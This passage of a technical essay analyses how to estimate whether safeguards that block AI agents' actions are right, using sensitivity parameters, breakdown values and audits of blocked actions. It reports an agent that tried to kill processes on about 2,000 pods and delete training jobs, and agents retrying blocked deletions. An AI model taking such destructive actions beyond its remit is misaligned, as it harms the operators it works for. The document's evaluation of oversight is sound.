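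But there would be almost no allowed actions to compare. A deterministic program either blocks every action with the same inputs or allows every one. For the blocked actions, p is undefined, so Γ times p is too. This is why Mansouri and Rambachan and colleagues assume overlap. Guerdan and colleagues assume a stronger version, which requires both decisions to be possible even given the unrecorded factors. This rules out a reviewer who never allows a certain kind of harmful action.

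Coarser features restore overlap. The classifier allows some shell commands and blocks others, so p exists for shell commands as a group. But the command's text is then a confounder, even though it is in the log, because it affects both the classifier's decision and the harm, and the analyst has left it out of the comparison. The analyst has to choose between detailed features, for which Γ is small but p is missing, and broad ones, for which p is available but Γ is large and hard to judge.

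Randomness in the safeguard can remove the need for a sensitivity parameter for some actions. Some classifiers, like Cursor's, do not always give the same answer to the same case. If chance alone decided which copies of an action ran, the harm rate among those that ran is a fair estimate for those that didn't. If the company knows how likely the classifier was to allow each action, it can also use those probabilities as weights when it evaluates a different safeguard. This works only for borderline actions, because a command that the classifier blocks every time has no allowed copies. Such commands may well make up most of the blocks.

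Even where overlap exists, narrow groups can give misleading answers. Suppose the safeguard allowed 300 payments to new accounts and none did harm. Then p is 0, and the odds formula gives a block precision of 0 for every finite Γ. But the allowed payments may have been harmless because the safeguard caught all the fraudulent ones, which would make the actual Γ infinite. With no harm in 300 cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 1%. Using 1% for p and 1,000 for Γ raises the upper bound on block precision from 0 to 91%. The formula therefore becomes less informative about blocked actions as the safeguard removes more of the harm from the allowed ones.

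### When the reviewer is a person

A human reviewer can act on information that isn't in any log. The reviewer may have heard in a meeting that a project is closing, or may recognise a supplier's name on a refund, so even detailed features don't remove this confounding. People are also less consistent than programs, so they are more likely to block some actions and approve similar ones. Sensitivity models therefore fit human review best.

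Guerdan and colleagues study a similar case in medicine, using a synthetic version of a dataset with about 48,000 patients. Doctors decided whom to enrol in a care programme after seeing a risk score and talking to the patient, but the data contain only the score and other recorded facts. The researchers might have compared strict doctors with lenient ones if they had known which doctor saw which patient, but they didn't, so they used Tan's model. In simulations with Λ set to 1.4, their intervals contained the true values when the actual confounding stayed within that limit, but not when it exceeded it.

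Rambachan and colleagues think limits on past human decisions are hard to reason about, and prefer to limit the outcomes directly. Nobody knows how strongly a private impression influenced a judge or a doctor. Several people may also have contributed to the decision, as with the bank loans that applicants declined, and a single Γ has to cover all of them.

For an automated safeguard, though, the decision is usually easier to reason about than the outcome. Engineers can run the classifier on as many labelled test cases as they like and measure how often it blocks harmful and harmless ones, which they can't do with a judge's past rulings. They still have to argue that the test cases resemble live traffic. With a human reviewer, they could plant test cases among real requests, but a reviewer who knows the people and projects involved may judge the real requests differently from the planted ones.

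Hidden information that lasts a whole session also makes useful bounds harder to obtain. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, applies a limit like Tan's to a series of decisions. When the hidden factor changes independently at each step, he obtains useful bounds on how well a different policy would have done. When it persists, as a patient's poverty does between hospital visits, existing methods give bounds too wide to be useful. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) gives each of two successive decisions its own limit, so the analyst can assume less confounding at one step than at the other. Block precision avoids most of this problem because "harmful if run" concerns one action at a time. The problem returns if a company wants to know how much harm an agent would have done over a whole session under another reviewer,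 who might have lacked the same inside knowledge at every step.

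## Choosing a parameter value and finding where the verdict changes

In the running example, an odds ratio Γ of 10 gives a block precision of 1%, and a Γ of 10,000 gives 91%. The log is compatible with both, so an analyst who wants to defend a particular value needs other evidence. A company can get such evidence in several ways, all imperfect, but it may not need a precise value. To decide whether the blocks do more good than harm, it only has to know whether Γ is above a certain threshold, which the log helps to locate.

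### Hiding a feature that the log records

An analyst can't measure the effect of a feature that is missing from the log, but can hide a recorded feature and see how much difference that makes. The earlier example split actions into shell commands and other actions. Assuming for now that blocked actions are as harmful as allowed ones of the same kind, 1% of the 900 blocked shell commands were harmful and almost none of the 100 other blocked actions were, for a total of about 9 harmful blocks. An analyst who ignored the kind of action would expect only 1 and would need a Γ of about 9 to reach the right answer, so hiding this feature creates an odds ratio of about 9.

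The company might then argue that the features still unrecorded matter about as much as the kind of action. Using a Γ of 9 within each kind gives a block precision of 7.5%. This assumption may be wrong, however. Developers tend to record the features they think are important, which suggests that the unrecorded ones matter less. But a classifier reads the whole text of a command, which is probably far more informative than the label "shell command". If so, 9 is much too low.

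Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) hid features on a larger scale in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*. They used 165,000 criminal cases, in which a judge either released the defendant without payment or set bail, to predict how many defendants would miss court under a different release rule. They made a synthetic copy of the data in which they knew whether each defendant would miss court under either decision. Then they hid most of the 64 recorded features, leaving only age, or age and gender, or age, gender and the number of court dates previously missed.

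This let them check some commonly suggested parameter values against the truth. They assumed a hidden factor that could double both the odds of bail and the odds of missing court, then one that could triple both. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also varied the share of defendants with the hidden factor from 10% to 90%. The resulting ranges still often missed the true rate. They were also about equally wide however many features the researchers had hidden, so a value that suited one dataset could be quite wrong for another.

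### Planted actions and earlier audits

A company can also plant harmful actions among the agents' proposals, set up to have no effect if allowed, and count how many the safeguard blocks. Suppose it blocks 160 of 200, or 80%. If it blocks real harmful actions at the same rate, the 99 that got through are the 20% it missed, so it blocked 396 others. Block precision is then 39.6% and Γ is about 655.

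Planted actions may be easier to catch than real ones. If the safeguard catches only half of real harm, Γ is 110. Anthropic's auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands planted in the study with hired testers, but 83% of the real overeager actions. These were different tests and the second had only 52 cases, so the gap may be chance. Even so, with the running example's log, Γ is about 4,000 at 89% and about 930 at 83%. When a safeguard catches most harm, a small error in its estimated detection rate changes Γ a lot.

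Estimating Γ from an earlier audit avoids the need for artificial cases. Suppose that last year, when the allowed harm rate was also 0.1%, the company examined a random sample of 200 blocks and judged 60 of them correct. Precision was then 30%, which gives a Γ of about 430, or roughly 320 to 580 allowing for sampling error.

The company should carry over Γ rather than the 30% precision. If its agents now propose half as many harmful actions and the safeguard's error rates haven't changed, the harm rate among allowed actions falls to about 0.05%. The same Γ then gives a precision of 18%.

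But the error rates may well have changed if the company has switched to a new agent model, updated the classifier or attracted cleverer attackers. A change in the kind of work can matter even more, as auto mode's results on ambiguous requests showed, so an audit of one workload is poor evidence about another.

### Placing a prior on Γ

An analyst can use a prior, which gives every possible value of Γ a probability, instead of choosing a single value. Suppose the analyst thinks Γ is most likely around 200 and is 90% sure that it is between 20 and 2,000. With the running example's log, precision is then probably between 2% and 67%, with a 95% chance that it is above 2%. A more sceptical colleague, whose prior has the same shape but is centred on 50, would put that chance at 74%.

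Jung and colleagues put their prior on a whole model of confounding, in which a defendant's hidden risk makes the judge more likely to set bail and the defendant more likely to miss court. They group defendants by predicted risk and let the effect of hidden risk vary between groups, while assuming that neighbouring groups are similar. The model allows more confounding when the groups are smaller. They chose 1,000 defendants per group after trying the model on the synthetic data, where its 95% intervals contained the true rates and widened when more features were hidden.

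They then applied the model to the real cases, in which judges had released 69% of defendants and 13% of all defendants had missed a court date. Even after allowing for hidden risk, some algorithmic rules could release more people with fewer missed dates. An analysis that ignored hidden risk underestimated the rate of missed dates for rules that released nearly everyone, as one would expect if judges had good reasons for setting bail.

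This approach works well in the synthetic tests, but the researchers warn that an unreasonable model of confounding gives unreasonable intervals. They also had outcomes for both bail decisions. Jung and colleagues report that 9% of defendants who had to pay bail missed court, compared with 15% of those released without payment. Blocked actions have no outcomes at all, so the analysis leaves a prior on a safeguard's Γ largely unchanged.

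### Working backwards from the decision

Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with a conclusion, such as "the treatment helps at least half of the people who get it", and look for the weakest assumptions that would support it, which reverses the usual order. The breakdown value is the value of a sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion stops holding. They trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski.

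Suppose the company wants to conclude that its blocks are worthwhile, and that preventing one harmful action is worth 50 times the cost of one false block. Blocking pays if the value of the correct blocks exceeds the cost of the mistaken ones:

50q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/51, or about 2%

So 20 correct blocks in 1,000 are enough, since they are worth 1,000 false blocks and there are only 980. (This assumes that a blocked agent doesn't do the same damage by another route.) At the break-even point the odds of harm among blocked actions are 1 to 50. Among allowed actions they are 1 to 999. The breakdown value is therefore 999 / 50, or about 20. More generally, if a prevented harm is worth k false blocks:

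breakdown value of Γ = (1 − p) / (kp)

Now suppose the company is confident only that Γ is between 100 and 10,000. Block precision could then be anywhere from 9% to 91%, but the safeguard is worth having throughout that range. Its net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 3,600 false blocks at one end and 45,400 at the other.

The answer depends heavily on the cost ratio:

| Value of a prevented harm, in false blocks | Precision needed | Detection rate needed | Γ needed |
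|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.5% | 999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 47.9% | 100 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 16.5% | 20 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2 |

The detection rates are probably easier to judge than the odds ratios. If the safeguard caught 80% of the planted actions, at a cost ratio of 50 the verdict would change only if it caught fewer than 17% of real ones. At a cost ratio of 1, the same test would count against the safeguard, because 80% is below the 83.5% it would need.

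Above a ratio of 999, blocking actions at random would do more good than harm. But so would blocking the average allowed action, so the company shouldn't be running these agents at all.

The 1,000 blocks can also be worthwhile overall even if some of them are not. At a ratio of 50, blocking shell commands is worthwhile if Γ within that group is above 2, because 1% of allowed shell commands do harm. For other actions, which are much safer, Γ would have to be above 225. The company might reasonably keep blocking suspicious shell commands and relax the safeguard for everything else.

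### When two assumptions are in doubt

The breakdown value of 20 assumes that all 99 harmful allowed actions caused harm. If investigators had wrongly blamed the agents for a third of these cases, leaving 66, the breakdown value would rise to 30. If only 33 were genuine, it would be 60. Plotting the required Γ against the number of genuine cases gives what Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier, the boundary between the combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion and those that leave it undecided. If investigators instead found only half of the harm, the breakdown value would fall to 10, so for any given Γ, missed harm can only strengthen the case for blocking.

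Masten and Poirier use the method to study how having been a child soldier in northern Uganda affected people's wages. Their baseline assumes that chance decided who became a soldier and that soldiering did not change how people ranked by earnings. Sufficiently weak conclusions held even when both assumptions partly failed. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to failures of the rank assumption but not necessarily to failures of the chance assumption. The same trade-off between the strength of a conclusion and its robustness applies to a safeguard. Claiming a precision of at least 2% requires a Γ of 20, while claiming at least 90% requires a Γ of about 9,000.

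A breakdown value is useful in practice because it is a single number even when precision is an interval. It gives the client in Jerry Hausman's objection the point they need, though that point describes an assumption rather than the precision itself. Sampling error in the allowed harm rate puts the breakdown value between about 16 and 25, so a cautious company would want evidence that Γ is above 25.

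### Detained defendants in New York

Some conclusions have no breakdown value because they hold under every assumption considered. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could do better than New York City's judges at choosing which defendants to release before trial. They trained it on the records of released defendants to predict failure to appear in court. The judges had released 74% of defendants. In a simulation where the algorithm released the same number but picked those with the lowest predicted risk, failures to appear dropped by about 25%.

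This simulation releases some people whom the judges had detained. The researchers first assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features, then assumed that some of them were much riskier than they looked.

They used the most lenient fifth of judges to decide how many. If those judges released 80% of defendants at some level of predicted risk, the simulation kept the predicted rate for up to 80% of defendants at that level. For any further releases, it multiplied the predicted rate by a chosen factor, up to the point where every one of these defendants fails to appear:

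| Failure rate among the further releases | Fewer failures to appear, releasing the same number | Fewer people detained, with the same number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 25% | 42% |
| 1.5 times as high | 23% | 38% |
| Twice as high | 21% | 35% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 29% |
| Everyone fails to appear | 14% | 19% |

The algorithm does better than the judges in every row. A stronger claim, that it would prevent at least a fifth of failures, stops being true somewhere between two and three times the predicted rate. The basic result is robust because much of the gain comes from detaining high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

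The bound in the last row still depends on an assumption, because it keeps the predicted rate for defendants whom lenient judges would have released. Rambachan and colleagues treat this exercise as an informal version of their limit on the ratio of outcome rates between the two groups.

### A credit score for two income groups

Rambachan and colleagues applied that limit to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's personal loans and found a conclusion that was easier to overturn. They built a credit score from funded loans, about 2% of which had defaulted within five months, and tested whether it was less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes. The bank had funded only about a third of applications, so the answer depended on how the unfunded applicants would have repaid.

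If unfunded applicants would have defaulted as often as funded ones with the same recorded features, the score's error was 0.169 for the lower-income half and 0.136 for the higher-income half, a gap of 24%. (The paper calls these mean square errors, but they look like square roots of them. With a 2% default rate, predicting 2% for everyone gives a mean square error of about 0.02, and its square root is 0.14.)

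The researchers then allowed unfunded applicants to default more often than similar funded ones, up to some maximum ratio of default rates. The ranges of possible error for the two income groups begin to overlap when that ratio reaches 1.69, which is the breakdown value for the claim that the score is less accurate for people on lower incomes. The ratio of odds would be nearly the same because defaults are so rare here.

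A ratio of 1.69 is not extreme for people whom a bank may have turned down. But the overlap also requires a fairly specific pattern, in which unfunded applicants with higher incomes are about 1.69 times as risky as they look and those with lower incomes are no riskier than they look. If hidden risk were similar in both groups, the gap could remain at a larger ratio.

The result also depends on the measure of accuracy. Another common measure is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. By that measure, the score did about equally well for both groups from the start, at 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones. A ratio of just 1.25 made the two ranges overlap almost completely.

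Assumptions about hidden risk would affect individual applicants too. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, replacing the original score with one that allows unfunded applicants to be up to twice as risky would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. These figures come from the paper's May 2024 version. Rambachan and colleagues revised it in November 2025, and they still report in the new abstract that assumptions about confounding substantially affect both the risk predictions and the comparison between income groups.

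### Is the parameter arbitrary?

With any of these methods, somebody can pick Γ to get the answer they want. Using the same log, the seller of a safeguard can assume a Γ of 10,000 and advertise a precision of 91%, while a competitor can assume 10 and publish 1%, without either figure contradicting the data. Jung and colleagues make a related criticism of fixed sensitivity values, which an analyst has to tune by hand for each dataset.

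One response is to publish the precision at every value of Γ that anyone might consider plausible. This prevents anyone from hiding an inconvenient value and lets readers look up the one they believe. But a reader who has no idea what Γ should be will learn little from a curve that runs from 1% to 91%.

The company can also fix a range, and record the evidence for it, before looking at the results. This prevents it from adjusting the range afterwards, but not from choosing a generous one at the start. It helps if someone with no stake in the product chooses the range, and if a later audit of blocked actions could show that the choice was wrong.

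Giving the breakdown value is the best of these replies when there is a clear decision to make, because nobody has to choose Γ first. Readers only have to judge whether the real Γ is likely to be above or below the breakdown value. But a company can still manipulate the result. If it finds 20 uncomfortably high, it can declare that a prevented harm is worth 500 false blocks instead of 50, which lowers the breakdown value to 2. Or it can keep the ratio at 50 and analyse shell commands separately from other actions, which lowers the breakdown value for all the blocks together to 2.2. The separate analysis is legitimate, but readers need to know both the cost ratio and the list of features to decide whether a breakdown value of about 2 is reassuring.

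## Labelling a sample of blocked actions

A company can mostly avoid arguing about Γ by labelling a random sample of its blocked actions. Suppose it draws 100 of its 1,000 blocks at random, works out what each would have done, and finds that 40 would have been harmful. Block precision is then about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. The log alone is consistent with any precision from 0 to 100%. The audit needs no assumption about how blocked actions compare with allowed ones, but it needs a random sample and accurate labels. Accurate labels are hard to produce because the blocked actions never happened.

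### Drawing and grading the sample

Experts can judge whether a block was correct by reading the agent's session and asking the people whose files or customers were involved. Engineers can also replay the action in a sandbox, but they need a copy of the system as it was when the action was blocked, because a branch that a colleague was using in March may be abandoned by June.

The only way to see the real outcome of a blocked action is to let it run. The company could program the safeguard to release a random tenth of the blocked actions whose damage would be small and easy to undo. If 300 of the 1,000 blocked actions qualified, 30 would run, and at a precision of 40% about 12 of them would do harm. The results would apply only to low-stakes actions, so experts would still have to grade a sample of the other 700. If the experts also graded the 30 released actions before seeing the outcomes,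 the company would learn how often the experts are wrong about blocked actions, which it can't learn from allowed ones.

US health officials have used expert review on a similar problem. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for older Americans, require doctors to get approval in advance for some treatments. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an audit of 250 refusals drawn at random from those 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Specialists in Medicare's rules reviewed each file, and physicians judged whether the treatment was necessary where that mattered. The office estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That puts the insurers' precision at about 87%, measured against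 coverage rules rather than harm.

The office sampled some insurers more heavily than others. It drew 50 of the 5,177 refusals by the two insurers that refused most often, and 120 of the 2,514 by the nine that refused least. Each sampled refusal represented about 104 refusals in the first group and 21 in the second, so the office had to weight them accordingly in its estimate. A company might likewise grade 50 of its 900 blocked shell commands and 50 of its 100 other blocks. If 21 of the shell commands and 11 of the others were harmful, the raw share would be 32%, but the weighted estimate would be 40%, because shell commands make up 90% of the blocks.

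Some entries logged as blocks shouldn't be counted as blocks. In a parallel sample of 250 refusals to pay for treatment already given, the office discarded 67, including exact duplicates and bills that nobody expected the insurer to pay. At one insurer, it discarded 39 of the 70 sampled refusals. An agent that tries the same forbidden command ten times also creates repeated entries, so the company should decide before drawing the sample whether to count them as one block or ten.

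The number of blocks to grade depends on the decision. At a cost ratio of 50, the safeguard needs a precision of only 2%, and finding 3 harmful actions in a sample of 20 is enough to show that it exceeds that (the interval is 5% to 36%). At a ratio of 1, it needs a precision of 50%, and finding 40 harmful actions in 100 is barely enough to conclude that it falls short. Estimating precision to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 labels, or about 270 if the company only wants to know the precision for these 1,000 blocks.

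### Blocks that nobody can grade, and grading mistakes

Suppose the experts can't grade 30 of the 100 sampled blocks and judge 40 of the other 70 harmful. Leaving out the 30 gives a precision of 57%, but this assumes that ungradable blocks are harmful as often as gradable ones. Without that assumption, between 40 and 70 of the 100 were harmful, so precision is between 40% and 70% before allowing for sampling error. This is Manski's original bound with 30 missing labels instead of 1,000. Each of the 30 that the experts manage to resolve narrows the range by one percentage point, whether or not they judge it harmful.

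A large share of blocked actions could plausibly be impossible to grade. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses 125 hand-labelled agent actions, of which 54 (43%) are ambiguous, such as a command that discards code a programmer has not yet shared. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the 43% does not estimate how common ambiguous actions are in ordinary traffic. But a safeguard's blocks may well lean towards hard cases too.

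Graders also make mistakes. Let r be the share of sampled blocks that they call harmful, m the share of harmful actions they miss, and w the share of harmless actions they wrongly call harmful. Then r = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)w, and solving for precision gives:

q = (r − w) / (1 − m − w)

If r is 40% and each error rate is at most 10%, q is lowest, at 33% (0.3 / 0.9), when the graders catch every harmful action but wrongly flag a tenth of the harmless ones. It is highest, at 44% (0.4 / 0.9), when they flag no harmless actions but miss a tenth of the harmful ones. Grading mistakes matter more when few blocked actions seem harmful. If the graders flag only 5 of the 100, q could be anywhere from 0 to 5.6% under the same error limits, so all five flags could be mistakes.

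The two problems can occur together. With 30 ungradable blocks and the same error limits for the other 70, the range widens from 40%–70% to 37%–74%.

The limits on m and w need their own evidence, and human labels can be less accurate than they seem. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a language model decided which permissions an agent should have, and its answers exactly matched the human labels in 68.3% of a 60-record sample. After reviewers resolved the disagreements and set aside two ambiguous decisions, the match rate was 85.0%. About half of the model's apparent errors were therefore problems with the human labels. But a review that covers only disagreements can't find cases where the human and the model made the same mistake, so 85.0% may be too high.

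The Medicare audit had a similar asymmetry. If a physician thought a refused treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the office counted the refusal as wrong. If the physician thought it was unnecessary, the office normally accepted the refusal without a panel. The office was therefore more likely to catch physicians' mistakes that hurt the insurers than mistakes that favoured them, so the true rate of wrong refusals may be somewhat above 13.3%. A company can avoid this bias by giving a second grader a random selection of all graded blocks, including those that seemed obvious. It can also mix in some allowed actions, so that the graders don't know which actions the safeguard blocked and can't defer to it.

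### Complaints and appeals

Many companies already review the blocks that users complain about, which is cheaper than a random audit. But users choose which blocks to complain about, so the sample isn't random. In an earlier study, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned about 75% of their own refusals when patients or doctors appealed. Applying that rate to all refusals would imply that the insurers were usually wrong, but the random audit found a rate of 13%. Some of the gap may come from the different years studied, or from appeals that succeeded because the doctor sent new documents. Still, people mostly appeal when they expect to win, and that alone could produce a large gap.

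*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in 2024 and that insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed. Even if every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the 88.5% that nobody appealed would have no label, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

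Counting only the reversals, by contrast, underestimates the number of wrong refusals. Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the refusals that the Medicare auditors judged wrong.

When a safeguard blocks an AI agent's action, the user may not notice. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative by itself after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Users therefore have little reason to override those denials, even the mistaken ones.

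### Auditing the most informative cases first

A random audit spends as much effort on a trivial block as on one that might have prevented a disaster. In *Hidden Tails* (November 2026), Mansouri proposes choosing which cases to label by how much uncertainty each label would remove relative to its cost. The method concerns tail risk, which here means a predictor's average error in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For example, a bank with repayment records for only some borrowers might want to know how badly its default predictions fail in the worst 5% of cases.

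The calculation starts with a limit on the odds ratio Γ, which gives a range for the probability of each hidden outcome. The analyst also picks a cut-off, above which losses count towards the tail, and calculates by how much the loss would exceed it under each possible outcome. Then:

priority = (width of the probability range × difference in excess loss) / cost of the label

Suppose a borrower has a predicted default risk of 10%, and similar borrowers with visible records default at the same rate. With a Γ of 3, the hidden probability is between 3.6% and 25%, a width of 0.214. The squared prediction error is 0.81 if the borrower defaults and 0.01 if not. With a cut-off of 0.5, the excess is 0.31 or zero, so at a cost of 1 the priority is 0.214 × 0.31, or about 0.07. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 50%, the outcome is as uncertain as possible and the hidden probability is between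 25% and 75%, but the priority is zero because the squared error is 0.25 either way, which is below the cut-off.

The analyst labels cases in order of priority until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed predictor and cut-off, this method requires the least labelling to reach a given target. The analyst can work out the whole order before seeing any new labels.

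To test the method, Mansouri took 53,367 LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes, in 20 different random patterns. Defaults had three times the odds of being hidden. Several rules then chose about 16% of the hidden outcomes to recover:

| Rule for choosing which outcomes to recover | Median share of the estimated ambiguity removed |
|---|---|
| Mansouri's priority | 61% |
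| Random choice | 16% |
| Outcomes most likely to be hidden | 9% |
| Most uncertain predictions | 0% |
| Highest predicted loss | 0% |
| Widest probability range | 0% |

The bottom three rules sound reasonable, but they spent the whole budget on loans whose outcomes made no difference to the tail.

The figure for random choice understates what a random audit can show, because the method treats each recovered label as information about that case only. Recovering 16% of the labels at random therefore removes about 16% of the ambiguity. With no limit on Γ, the same method would give the company's audit of 100 blocks a precision of 4% to 94%, because anywhere from 40 to 940 of the 1,000 blocks could be harmful. But the company can also use a random sample to draw inferences about the other 900 blocks, which is why the actual confidence interval is 31% to 50%. Mansouri acknowledges that an audit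 with known randomisation can identify more.

In other settings too, an evaluator must read many labels to reach a conclusion that holds whatever the unread labels are. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, asked how many labels an evaluator must read before the rest can no longer change which classifier is best, on a measure that penalised confident errors most. In 96 of 108 comparisons, reading 20% of the labels could not have been enough, and on average the evaluator needed 56% to 57% even when choosing the labels with hindsight. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of error can often read far fewer.

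Besides overlap, Mansouri's method requires a yes-or-no outcome, an upper limit on losses, and a limit Γ that holds separately for the audited cases and for those still hidden. The basic theory ignores sampling error in the audited labels. The 61% comes from an analysis that used the correct Γ of 3. When Mansouri assumed a Γ below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the true tail risk. With the correct value, they contained it in 11 to 14 of the 20 patterns, depending on the predictor and the size of the tail, and in 19 or 20 after being widened for sampling error.

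The method also recovers outcomes that already exist, such as a repayment record held by another company. Mansouri points out that learning how someone would have repaid a loan the bank never made requires a causal model or an experiment. So does learning what a blocked action would have done. An expert's label is a prediction of that outcome, and the only way to run the experiment is to release the action.

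Every block counts equally toward block precision, so a random audit is the better choice. A company worried about rare disasters can keep the selection random but give high-stakes blocks a greater chance of being picked, then weight the results to correct for this, as the Medicare auditors did with their groups of insurers. Every block still has some chance of selection, so the weighted sample represents all of them.

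### Adding sampling error to a range

The range of 40% to 70% for the audit with 30 ungradable blocks applies only to the 100 sampled blocks. Another sample of 100 would give a somewhat different range, so the range for all blocks has to be wider. The standard error is about 4.9 points at the lower end and 4.6 at the upper end. The usual 95% interval extends the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives 30% to 79%.

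Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that this is wider than it needs to be if the aim is to capture the true precision. The usual interval has a 95% chance of containing the entire range of possible values. But the true precision is a single number, and it can't be close to 40% and 70% at once. If it is close to 40%, there is almost no risk that it lies above the interval, so the whole 5% chance of error can go to the lower side, and the same reasoning applies at the upper end. The multiplier then drops to 1.64:

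| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Range before sampling error | 40% | 70% |
| 95% interval for the true precision | 32% | 78% |
| 95% interval for the whole range | 30% | 79% |

A company deciding whether to keep its own safeguard can use the narrower interval. If it publishes the audit, the wider interval is safer because it allows for sampling error whatever each reader assumes about the ungradable blocks. The earlier range of 33% to 44%, which allowed for grading mistakes, widens to 24% to 53% for the true precision.

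The smaller multiplier makes the interval too short when the range is narrow. If one block in 100 were ungradable, multiplying by 1.64 would give an interval 17 points wide, compared with 19 points if the experts had graded every block, so losing a label would make the audit seem more precise. Imbens and Manski fix this with a multiplier that depends on the width of the range. For this audit, it is about 1.87 with one ungradable block and 1.68 with five, and it approaches 1.64 as the number of ungradable blocks grows.

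Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general proof depends on an unstated condition, that the estimate of the range's width is very precise whenever the range is narrow. Missing labels meet this condition because the width is the share of cases without labels. The condition may fail if the floor and ceiling come from different sources, such as risk scores for the floor and a cap on overall harm for the ceiling. Stoye's alternative for such cases can produce an empty interval if the estimated floor is far enough above the ceiling, a sign that the assumptions contradict each other.

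### Clustered blocks and rare harms

All these intervals treat the sampled blocks as independent, but blocks from one session often share a cause. Suppose the company finds it easier to draw 20 sessions and grade all five blocks in each. If one misunderstood instruction caused all five blocks in a session, grading the fifth adds little to the first four. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by:

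1 + (blocks per session − 1) × correlation within sessions

With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 100 blocks give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval around 40% widens from 31%–50% to about 25%–57%. If the company wants to know how many of last month's 1,000 blocks were right, it can avoid most of this widening by drawing individual blocks at random from the whole log. But the correction still matters if the company wants to estimate the safeguard's precision next month and a few unusual sessions produced most of last month's blocks.

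The detection rate depends on both the audit and the 99 harmful actions that got through. If these events are independent, a count of 99 is compatible with an average of about 80 to 121. If 400 blocked actions were harmful, the detection rate is 80% (400 of 499). Combining the audit's sampling error with the uncertainty in the 99 gives an interval of about 75% to 85%. Grading all 1,000 blocks would only narrow the interval to about 77% to 83%, because the uncertainty in the 99 would remain.

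Rare harms also come in clusters. If the 99 harmful actions came from 33 incidents of three actions each, the company has observed only 33 independent events. The average could then plausibly be from 68 to 139 harmful actions. With 100 graded blocks, the interval for the detection rate widens to about 73% to 86%.

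## From block precision to prevented harm

To estimate prevented harm, a company needs some limit on how much harm each blocked action could have done, and ideally a comparison of whole runs with and without the safeguard. If an audit finds that 400 of 1,000 blocks were correct, reporting 400 prevented harms would give every harm the same weight and assume that the agent gives up after a block.

### Putting dollar limits on blocks

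Suppose the company believes that no single action could cost it more than $1 million. By the same worst-case reasoning as for the count of harmful blocks, its 1,000 blocks prevented between $0 and $1 billion in losses. That range is useless, mainly because it treats a $40 refund like a production database. Separate limits for different kinds of action work much better:

| Largest possible loss per action | Blocked actions | Largest possible total |
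|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | $0.9 million |
| $50,000 | 95 | $4.75 million |
| $1 million | 5 | $5 million |
| All blocks | 1,000 | $10.65 million |

The ceiling falls by almost 99%. Just five blocks now make up 47% of it, and the most expensive 100 make up 92%.

Knowing the precision barely lowers the ceiling on prevented harm. If 400 of the blocks were correct, the ceiling only drops to $10.05 million, because the 400 could include all 100 of the expensive ones. They could also all be cheap ones, in which case the safeguard saved at most $400,000. Grading the 100 expensive blocks would lower the ceiling far more. If 2 of the 5 most expensive blocked actions and 30 of the next 95 would have been harmful, the ceiling is $4.4 million, even if the other 900 are never graded.

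The loss limits may be hard to defend. If a payment tool cannot send more than $1,000, the company has a firm limit for that tool. For leaked source code, someone has to guess the limit, and without one there is no upper bound on the loss prevented. Moving one block from the class with the lowest limit to the class with the highest adds $999,000 to the upper bound, more than all 900 blocks in the lowest class contribute.

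Anthropic describes a session in which its model Claude tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode stopped it. This might appear in the log as one block or a few, and the harm would have depended on details such as how recently the jobs had saved their progress.

Anthropic has graded harm on a scale where 0 is a reversible change to local files, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is something like leaking a company's entire source code. Graders could use such a scale to sort blocks into classes, but they couldn't add up the scores to measure total harm, because ten harms of severity 1 are far less bad than one of severity 10.

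### What the agent does next

Even with good dollar limits, adding up correct blocks can overstate the benefit. If an agent tries to delete the same database five times and the safeguard stops it each time, the log contains five correct blocks, but at most one loss was prevented. If a sixth attempt succeeds, the five blocks did not prevent the loss.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026) includes a small experiment that tracked what agents did after a block. It tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether an agent would still propose a tool call if outside text influenced it less. The researchers chose 14 tasks and ran each one five times with AttriGuard and five times without it in each of three settings. In the first setting the outside text was clean, in the second it agreed with the user, and in the third it conflicted with the user.

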